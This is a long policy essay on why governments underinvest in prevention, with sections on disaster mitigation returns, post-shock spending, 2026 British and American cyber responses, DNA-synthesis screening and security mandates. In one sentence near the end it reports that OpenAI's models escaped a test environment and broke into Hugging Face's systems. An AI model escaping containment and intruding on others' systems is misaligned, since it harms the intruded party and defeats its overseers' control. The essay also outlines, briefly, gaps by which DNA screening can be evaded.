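The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, while underprovision depends on the value of the next dollar spent. If the government funded the most urgent projects first, the next one will be less valuable. It would still be worthwhile unless its return per dollar were less than a fifteenth of the average, or less than a third if the average is at the bottom of the range.

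Healy and Malhotra used observational data, so something else about the counties that received money might explain part of the fall in damage. They did allow for the fact that counties often receive preparedness money after an unusually bad disaster and would probably have had less damage next time anyway. The estimate covers floods, storms, fires and earthquakes, which have a long record of damage. AI has no comparable record, so it would be a mistake to use $15 as the return on resilience to AI.

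### When rational voters punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that fully rational voters could behave the same way. In their model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They know that incumbents are spending too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates anyway and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

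An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and 20% would use a prevention programme to enrich their friends. The country needs the programme in one term out of ten, and only the politician in office can tell when. Honest politicians would fund the programme only in those terms, while corrupt ones would fund it every term.

Out of 100 politicians, 8 honest and 20 crooked ones would then spend, so 71% of the spenders would be crooked. A challenger has a 20% chance of being crooked, so a sensible voter replaces any incumbent who spends. Honest politicians who want to stay in office therefore avoid spending even when the need is real, and crooked ones avoid it to look honest. As a result, nobody builds the defence, and almost every incumbent wins re-election.

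These voters need to know whether this particular programme is necessary. Telling them that prevention is valuable would achieve nothing, because they already know that. If an independent engineer announced when the programme was needed, both kinds of politician would spend on it then, and voters would have no reason to treat the spending as a bad sign.

### A four-year term and a 2% risk

Even a politician whom everyone trusts may have little to show for prevention by the next election. Suppose a $100 million programme would prevent a $2 billion loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The programme saves an average of 2% × $2 billion = $40 million a year, so it repays its cost in 2.5 years. Over a four-year term it saves $160 million on average, and the savings continue after that.

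But even without the programme, the disaster wouldn't happen in 92% of four-year terms (0.98⁴). A politician who refuses the programme can spend the $100 million on something visible and probably won't be blamed. The cumulative chance of the disaster takes about 34 years, or more than eight terms, to reach 50%.

The money would be easier to defend as part of a larger group of programmes. If a government ran 30 programmes like this against unrelated threats, there would be a 91% chance that at least one threat arrived within a term. Voters might then see a defence working, provided its effects are visible, as when a flood wall holds back a river. They would see nothing comparable when a routine update repairs a software flaw.

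Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters think only about the next few months. Relief spending won about as many votes when the researchers counted the last three years of it as when they counted only the last year, and preparedness spending won none in either case. This doesn't settle whether short electoral terms matter, since a flood wall finished before an election may not hold back a flood until decades later.

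### Small benefits and large bills

Mancur Olson's theory of collective action also explains why large groups lose political arguments to small ones. Suppose a security rule would cost three software suppliers $10 million each a year and save 50 million customers $2 each a year. Each supplier has good reason to hire lobbyists, but customers have little reason to write to a politician over $2. A legislature that responds only to those who lobby it will reject the rule, even though it would save customers $100 million a year and cost suppliers $30 million.

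In Rose's paradox, too, a large total benefit is divided into shares too small for anyone to notice. But a small organised group can also push spending up when it receives the money and taxpayers share the bill. Consultants made a lot of money from the year 2000 computer repairs, though Quiggin thinks they amplified an existing fear rather than created it. Security companies that sell protection against AI have a similar interest in higher spending today.

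### Relief that people can count on

A town that expects the national government to rescue it after a disaster has less reason to prepare. The economist James Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. The helper would like to declare in advance that it won't help, so that people take care, but people don't believe this because refusing help after a disaster would be cruel.

Suppose a $6 million flood wall would protect a town from a flood that has a 10% chance of happening during the wall's life and would do $100 million of damage. The wall would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so it is worth building. In the three years before the 1988 election, federal relief came to 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage, according to Healy and Malhotra. At that rate, the town would bear $8.9 million of the expected loss and would build the wall. By the 2004 election, relief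 had risen to 59 cents per dollar. The town would then bear only $4.1 million of the expected loss and would have no financial reason to build.

Evidence that people take fewer precautions because they expect relief is harder to find. Healy and Malhotra found that counties which had received more relief did not suffer significantly more damage later. But this is a weak test, because a county can also come to expect relief by seeing its neighbours receive it. In the 1990s, only 20% to 27% of households in areas at high risk of flooding had flood insurance. This could be because people expected relief, but it could equally be because they didn't know the risk.

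Insurance can also make people careless, but insurers can charge careless customers more, while governments rarely charge a flooded town for relief. A government could pay full relief only to places that had prepared, but few ministers would refuse to help a hospital that had failed to keep backups once its patients were in danger. Requiring the backups beforehand is more realistic.

### Voters who want prevention

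Evidence is growing that voters care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. When respondents had to choose between disaster prevention and relief, 69% put prevention first and 20% put relief first. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and a second survey in 2023 gave similar results after concern about COVID-19 had faded.

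Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors up for re-election, and told respondents that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 points with more spending on relief.

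Supporting prevention in a survey is easy, so the study also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster preparedness on general election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects. Eleven cases are too few for the difference to be meaningful, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the high approval rate is still evidence that the public is not indifferent to preparedness.

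These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Survey respondents learn exactly what the governor spent on prevention, and referendum voters see the spending on the ballot, but hardly anyone knows about it in an ordinary election. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that also traced opposition to missing information or misconceptions, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians seem to be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

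The survey also gives some evidence on Gailmard and Patty's explanation. Respondents rated the danger of corruption between a "fair" and a "good" reason to prefer relief, below several other reasons, so suspicion of waste exists but probably isn't the main obstacle. Short, one of the survey's designers, advises officials to spend more, but with conditions. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain what it is for.

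Popular prevention measures aren't always the best ones. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports an experiment in which people assumed that expensive problems need expensive solutions. A voter who thinks this way might prefer a billion-dollar AI defence centre to a cheap rule about backups, even if the rule would prevent more harm.

### Making prevention visible and hard to cancel

Governments can try to make prevention visible. In the late 1990s FEMA, the US disaster agency, ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra report that between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' vote share changed 1.9 points more favourably in participating counties than elsewhere. They consider this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in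 other ways.

The new Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the same day that the programme reportedly helped to limit damage from an earthquake near Seattle. A president has little reason to continue a programme that people associate with the other party.

Money committed for many years is harder to cancel. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks. Companies needed a long commitment because a new drug takes years to develop. Later Congresses still moved some of the money to other uses.

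Long commitments can also keep wasteful programmes running. Some governments had planned to run their year 2000 programmes for several years but closed them within months when nothing happened. A ten-year fund would have made that sensible decision harder. Combining long funding with regular checks by outside reviewers who can recommend stopping would be safer.

An independent agency could do those reviews and also announce when new spending is needed, as the engineer does in the example of honest and crooked politicians. Its head would need a term that doesn't end with the government's. But an agency that exists because of a threat has a reason to exaggerate it. Quiggin suggests formally assigning someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" did when the Church considered candidates for sainthood.

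Agencies can also publish near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls in confidence to NASA, which publishes them without names so people can learn about a danger before it kills anyone. For AI, the equivalent would be a report that an intruder got into a hospital's computer systems but care continued because the backups worked. This requires an agency willing to publish, and the US government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

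A government could measure how many common attacks its spending prevents. If 200 towns apply for security help and there is money for only 100, it could choose the 100 by lottery and count the break-ins in both groups. If the unprotected towns had 20 and the protected towns had 8, the minister could tell voters that the programme had prevented about 12. This method wouldn't work for a disaster that would strike the whole country at once, because no part of the country would be left for comparison.

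## Underinvestment or overreaction after a shock

Once a disaster has shown that a threat is real, money that politicians refused for years can arrive within weeks. People who study floods and epidemics complain that it arrives too late and stops too soon, while those who study terrorism complain that the United States spent far too much after 2001. Both could be right if societies spend too little on most risks in most years, and too much after a salient shock, meaning a vivid recent disaster that draws attention and money to one risk.

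### What a dollar of mitigation saves

The best-known evidence of underinvestment comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that the US Congress set up. Its *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) covers protection against floods, wind, earthquakes and fires.

| Type of protection | Average saving per dollar |
|---|---|
| Adopting modern building codes | $11 |
| Projects funded by federal grants | $6 |
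| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $4 |

The institute's researchers estimated how often hazards of each size would strike and modelled the damage with and without the protection. They added up the difference over the life of the building, usually 75 years, counting repairs, lost business, injuries and deaths. For the grants, they estimated that $27 billion spent over 23 years would save $160 billion.

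Much of that saving comes decades later, so the result depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future dollar loses value. The institute's main figures use about 2.2%, but federal guidance at the time also called for a calculation at 7%. If a project saves the same amount every year for 75 years, a benefit-cost ratio of 6 at 2.2% falls to about 2.3 at 7%.

The grant figure also overstates the return on mitigation in general, because FEMA usually funds only projects that have already passed a cost-benefit test. The $11 figure compares modern codes with those of about 1990, so it reflects a generation of improvements and is of little use for predicting the return on the next edition. The International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped fund the research. Still, even at 7%, the next grant project could return half as much per dollar as the average one and pay for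 itself. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15 per dollar, which is based on recorded damage instead of a model, also suggests that mitigation saves more than it costs.

### Pandemic budgets

The usual pattern is panic followed by neglect, as an international working group convened by the World Bank put it in the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress provided $940 million for 2002 through the main federal grant that helps states and localities prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the grant had fallen to $675 million, according to the non-profit Trust for America's Health. After inflation, that is a cut of about half.

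Congress voted emergency funding of $6.1 billion for avian flu in 2005 and 2006, about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016, but Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion. Until then, officials relied partly on about $500 million moved from the Ebola funds.

A falling budget can be sensible if the laboratories and stockpiles already exist. But officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the swine flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 began.

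Governments spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19 relief but surprisingly little on preventing another pandemic. In 2022 President Biden asked for $81.7 billion over five years to prepare for the next one, and Congress refused most of it. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic like that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, and Biden's plan would have paid for itself if it cut that loss by just over 10%. The plan may have been badly designed, but Congress hardly overspent on prevention.

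### Counter-terrorism after 2001

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, make the case for overreaction in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They put the increase in US domestic security spending over the decade after the attacks of 11 September at more than $1 trillion. They didn't try to estimate the chance of another attack. Instead they asked how many attacks there would have to be for the extra money to break even:

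attacks per year = extra spending / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

By 2009 the extra spending was about $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart generously assumed that older security measures already removed half the risk and that the new money removed a further 45%. They set the loss from an attack at $100 million, based on a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. On these figures, the extra spending would justify its cost only if there were at least 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year ($75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45)), or more than four a day. Mueller's collection of cases contains about 50 Islamist plots against the United States in the whole decade.

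The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The same formula gives:

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, roughly the cost of 11 September | One every 14 months |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a large city | One every 30 years |

Defenders of the spending can point to the bottom row, where the whole budget is justified if terrorists would otherwise destroy a city every 20 years. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is far smaller, and most of the money went on measures that wouldn't stop a nuclear bomb.

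Gerald Brown and Louis Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that terrorists choose targets after looking at the defences, so a small number of plots may mean that the defences are working. This is a good objection to estimating the danger from past attacks. It is a weaker objection to a break-even figure of four attacks a day, because it is hard to believe that the defences deterred that many.

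Fear itself also causes harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September attacks because people drove instead of flying. Security measures that persuaded people to fly again would have saved lives even if they stopped no terrorists, though cheap measures would have reassured people as well as expensive ones.

Some of the new measures were excellent value. In an earlier study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost $180 million. A government that cut every counter-terrorism budget by the same percentage would also cut some of the measures that save the most lives per dollar.

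This complicates the comparison with floods. The $6 figure averages projects that had mostly passed a test, while Mueller and Stewart judged good and bad measures together. If they had looked only at cockpit doors, counter-terrorism would look underfunded too.

### Why shocks have such large effects

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a danger stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as likely.

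In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Sunstein explain how fear of a danger spreads through a population. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall an example. Someone with no information of their own hears a neighbour's warning and repeats it, and the next person hears two people agreeing. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. Activists, companies and officials who gain from the alarm can spread it further by publicising a striking case.

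One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television report linked it to cancer in children, parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm far exceeded the evidence. But the Environmental Protection Agency had already judged Alar a probable carcinogen and was moving to ban it. A cascade can explain why people became frightened so quickly without showing that they were wrong.

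In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher measured how long such a reaction lasts by tracking flood insurance in more than 10,000 US communities. He compared each community before and after a flood serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration, controlling for anything that affected the whole state in a given year. The share of people with insurance rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined, and the increase was gone after about nine years.

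One flood is weak evidence about the chance of another, so people who knew their town's flood history should hardly have reacted. Gallagher found that the pattern best fit people who learn from floods but then forget them, or who never heard about the earlier ones. Part of the jump in take-up arose because federal rules make many people who accept disaster aid buy insurance. But the aid rules can't explain why take-up also rose, by about a third as much, in places that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded community.

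The increase was also small. If 25% of high-risk households had insurance beforehand, a 9% increase would bring the share to about 27%, leaving most households uninsured even when alarm was highest.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

The PHP flaws became public on 21 October. On 26 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, shut down its online services after an intrusion, though payments continued. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the DWP confirmed a deliberate attack. Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

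Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI, then said later in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street kept to the weaker claim, and nobody named the agency that had made the assessment. Burnham may well be right, but a cascade could start when an official strengthens a claim like this without naming a source.

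The first British response to the PHP flaws was advice. NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* told organisations to prepare to update at once. Money followed on 24 October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security items:

- £165 million for defence against biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities
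- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence

PHP probably didn't create these spending plans, although they followed it quickly. It may have enlarged the sums or made them easier to defend, but governments normally take months to prepare a Budget, and the largest item has nothing to do with websites. Some of the cyber work was also already under way. On 12 October, Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had announced the expansion of pilots that used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

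These are announced sums, and some will take years to spend. Martin (2026) reports in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the institute's £120 million covers four years, or £30 million a year, and that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit for threats from autonomous AI agents. Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* that the Treasury gave no date for deploying the new cyber tools. Koopman (2026) describes a package of more than £700 million in *Budget 2026*, but that headline total is a poor guide to resilience because it also includes support for British technology firms.

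A week after the DWP attack, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced that hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure will not be allowed to pay ransoms, and that medium and large businesses will have to report attacks. It also promised £90 million to help smaller firms. Officials don't think the attack involved ransomware, so the ban would not have prevented it.

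The UK's ransomware proposals are more than two years old, according to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The government has also weakened them, so victims outside the sectors covered by the payment ban will have to disclose a payment only after making it, when officials can no longer block it. The weaker version still needs a new law. A separate bill on the security of critical infrastructure isn't expected to take effect until 2028, and Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a House of Lords committee thinks the bill's standards fall short.

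In the United States, the clearest response was an order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for federal agencies to address exploited PHP flaws by 29 October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA has lost about a third of its staff, and in late August it stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to operators of critical infrastructure, according to McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* The administration's proposed budget for 2027 would give it $386 million less than it had in 2025.

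Acting director Nick Andersen has promised hundreds of new hires, but he was already planning more than 300 in March, months before the PHP emergency. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that leading Democrats, whose party won both houses in November, want to speed up the hiring and extend the grants for state and local governments.

| Measure | Older than the shock? | Position on 5 December |
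|---|---|---|
| UK: £130 million for the Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre | Probably | Announced, with no date for use |
| UK: ban on ransom payments | Yes | Needs a new law |
| UK: review of departments' defences | No | Ordered |
| US: deadline for fixing PHP flaws | No | Deadline passed |
| US: CISA's 2027 budget | Yes | Undecided, with a cut proposed |

The measures that clearly began with the shocks are a review and a deadline, and both are cheap. Six weeks is too short to judge a legislature, and the next Budgets will be a better test, but so far public spending shows little sign of overreaction.

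The bigger risk of overreaction may be hurried repairs. Blakeley (2026) writes in *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* that bugs reportedly caused recent outages at Microsoft and JP Morgan, and that bugs seem to be bringing down important systems more often as staff rush to fix flaws that AI has revealed. If so, some organisations would do better to spend another day testing a patch, at least when nobody is yet exploiting the flaw.

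### Would the new spending break even?

Mueller and Stewart's method works for these measures too. The Cabinet Office puts the Budget's cyber package at £154 million and the cost of cyberattacks to British organisations at almost £15 billion a year, so the package would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of one year's losses. The government is arguing for new powers and may have reason to overstate the losses, but even if the true figure were a third as large, the package would only need to prevent about 3%. This calculation doesn't show how much the spending will actually prevent. The DWP can't yet do the same calculation for its own losses, since a minister replied on 3 December that the department had made no estimate of what the attack cost it, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

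Other proposals would struggle to pass a cost-benefit test. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) calls for civil defence against AI-enabled attacks, including incentives for Americans to fit their homes with generators, solar panels and batteries. Suppose this cost $5,000 for each of 130 million households and the equipment lasted 15 years. The programme would then cost about $43 billion a year. If a blackout costs a household $200 a day, a week without power across the whole country would cost $182 billion. Even if the equipment prevented all of that loss, the programme would break even only if such a blackout happened about every four years. Having pipeline and factory operators practise working without computers, which the essay also suggests, would cost far less.

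### Testing the reconciliation

Suppose the right amount to spend on a risk is $100 million a year. A government spends $40 million a year for nine years, then spends $300 million in the tenth after a disaster. Its average is $66 million a year, so it has spent too little overall and too much in the final year.

The evidence for underinvestment is stronger than the evidence for overreaction. Mitigation seems to have been worth more than it cost, and pandemic budgets and flood insurance rise after a shock and then fall. But the claim that societies overspend on the last disaster rests largely on terrorism. Most households still went without insurance after floods, and Congress declined to pay for preparation after COVID-19. Perhaps terrorism is different because it has a human enemy and because no official wants to have relaxed airport security before the next attack. Cyberattacks also have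 a human enemy, but they have rarely killed people on camera.

Spending more after a shock is also sensible if the shock reveals much about the risk. Suppose experts think a country's yearly risk of a severe AI-enabled attack is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, for an average of 11%. One attack in the first year makes the higher figure ten times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 18%. A town with ten floods in the past century learns much less from an eleventh, which raises its estimate of the yearly flood risk from 10% to 10.9%. Because AI-enabled attacks have a short record, the DWP attack may justify a reaction that another flood would not.

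Five quiet years should then lower the estimate only to about 16%. If a government has returned to its old budget by that time, and neither the threat nor the price of defence has changed, the cut probably owes more to forgetting the shock than to evidence from the quiet years.

Several findings would count against the reconciliation. If extra spending in the year after a disaster still saved more than it cost, the problem would be too little spending all the time. If spending in quiet years saved less than it cost, the problem would be too much spending. Budgets that stayed level through shocks would also weaken it. The cleanest test, which none of the studies above performs, would measure the return on the next dollar spent on the same risk, by the same method, before and after a shock.

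Critics of AI alarm mostly object to where the money goes. Blakeley argues that the main danger is people using AI for familiar crimes such as stealing passwords, and that the poorest suffer most. On that view, £40 million for a unit on autonomous agents may be a response to this summer's headlines. Blakeley is probably too quick to dismiss the danger from agents, because in July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But the point about ordinary fraud is good, and few of the new British sums seem aimed at it.

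Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will soon become superintelligent, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They still recommend investing in resilience because it helps under many assumptions about AI. A sceptic and an alarmed official could therefore agree to pay for a hospital's backups even if they agreed on little else. This makes backups a safer purchase than a defence against one particular kind of attack.

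## Security mandates and who pays for them

A government that wants every hospital to keep offline backups can buy them itself or pass a law requiring hospitals to buy their own. The law costs the treasury very little, which is a large part of its appeal to politicians. Hospitals and their patients pay instead, as electricity customers do when a law like this covers electricity companies.

### How a minimum standard stops free riding

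Kunreuther and Heal's model of linked networks shows why firms might welcome such a law. If protection costs each of two linked firms $150,000 a year, then neither buys it, and each expects to lose $280,000 a year to break-ins. A law that forces both to buy protection leaves each firm $130,000 a year better off.

The law works only if firms can't expect to save money by breaking it. A firm whose neighbour has already complied would save $50,000 a year by not complying, because its $150,000 of protection prevents only $100,000 of its own losses. If inspectors catch one in ten violators each year, the fine has to exceed $500,000 to deter the firm. A regulator with few inspectors therefore needs very large fines, which small firms may be unable to pay.

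Minimum standards work well when everyone's security depends on the weakest participant. They are less useful when everyone is waiting for one team to produce a fix. A law requiring website owners to install PHP updates promptly would not have produced the missing fix. A uniform standard can also force some organisations to buy protection that isn't worth its price, such as backups for a hospital that criminals almost never attack.

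### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order face similar incentives. Screening orders costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. Private groups began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, calls the vast majority of suppliers "good actors" but says some are not, according to ARI's advocacy brief *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

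Even well-intentioned suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids miss dangerous orders. *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, describes ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus under simple disguises. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent them.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. NIST will send test orders to see whether the screening works. Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised,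 apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It replaces a 2024 framework that never took full effect. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the old framework would have required screening sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from April 2025 and of 50 or more from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement arrived 15 months late, so the strictest screening will start about a year later than planned.

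The policy's bigger weakness is that it doesn't cover research without federal funding, which makes up about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States. A supplier that serves only private customers can skip screening, and an attacker could exploit that gap.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other gaps that experts have found in the policy. Esvelt notes that a customer could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. NIST also has to do a lot of work quickly, but the policy provides no matching funding, and the administration has proposed cutting NIST's laboratory budget by more than $100 million.

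Congress could close the funding loophole. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, S. 3741, that would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January, and NTI is already asking for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

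Unusually, much of the industry is asking for the law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June alongside leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Supporting the law costs the AI companies nothing because they don't sell DNA. The DNA makers would have to pay, but the law would impose the same cost on their cheaper rivals. A mandate should apply to all competitors in this way, but it also gives the largest companies a reason to push for rules that small competitors can't afford. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists such regulatory capture among the main risks.

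Even a complete American law would not cover foreign suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Mehta and Hopkins think access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to adopt screening. This is plausible for companies that want American customers, but the law would give the others no new reason to screen.

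### Four cyber mandates

Cybersecurity mandates have a longer record than those for DNA screening. North America's power companies have had to follow security standards for more than 15 years. The industry drafts them through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. The EU's NIS2 directive sets a minimum level of security for essential services, and its Cyber Resilience Act sets one for hardware and software on sale. Britain is rewriting the cybersecurity rules it adopted in 2018, when it was still in the EU.

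| | Main duty | Largest penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid standards | Control access, assess patches and plan for recovery on systems that run the bulk grid | More than $1 million per violation per day | In force, with new monitoring duties due from 2028 |
| NIS2 | Manage cyber risk in 18 sectors, including energy, health and water | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force through national laws, many of which came late |
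| Cyber Resilience Act | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and keep them updated | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Extend the 2018 rules to more organisations and strengthen them | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Still before Parliament in October |

EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't fully done so. The Cyber Resilience Act applies without national laws, and its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026).

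The British bill would cover data centres, companies that run other firms' computer systems, and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The House of Commons passed it in June, and a House of Lords committee debated it in September, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records. In August the government proposed adding a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (2026). On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

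The Cyber Resilience Act is probably the best suited of the four to helping organisations that can't defend themselves, because it gives the work to manufacturers. It also addresses part of the PHP problem. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it writes. But nobody has to pay the maintainers for the time they spend checking the fix.

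### What the rules cost and achieve

Most of the figures for these mandates are forecasts that officials made while arguing for them. When the European Commission proposed NIS2, it expected newly covered firms to raise their security spending by up to 22% in the first years and fewer incidents to save €118 billion over ten years. For the Cyber Resilience Act, it estimated compliance costs of about €29 billion and savings of €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The Act might still be worthwhile even if the Commission is wrong by a factor of ten, but the Commission simply assumed that the rules would prevent a large share of incidents.

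A 2022 British government review found that about half the operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their security policies since the 2018 rules began. This shows that the rules changed some behaviour, but a stronger policy may not stop an intruder, and some operators would have made these changes anyway.

The evidence on the grid standards is mostly about enforcement. In 2019 one power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, or about $79,000 each. The number of violations shows that inspectors were checking and that a large company had neglected mandatory standards for years, but not how many break-ins the standards prevented. A regulator could learn more by using a lottery to decide which of a set of similar companies must meet its next requirement first, then running the same simulated attack on both groups' networks before the rest have to comply.

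### Compliance without security

The US retailer Target passed an audit against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, hackers got into its network through its heating contractor. An auditor checks a sample of systems against a list of requirements on particular days, so an attacker needs to find only one system that the audit missed. When penalties depend on the list, managers also have a reason to move money from useful security work that isn't on it to less useful work that is.

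Written standards become outdated too. The North American grid standards require companies to assess new security patches at least every 35 days, and allow another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk. A company could leave a flaw open for 70 days and still comply. Attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the PHP announcement.

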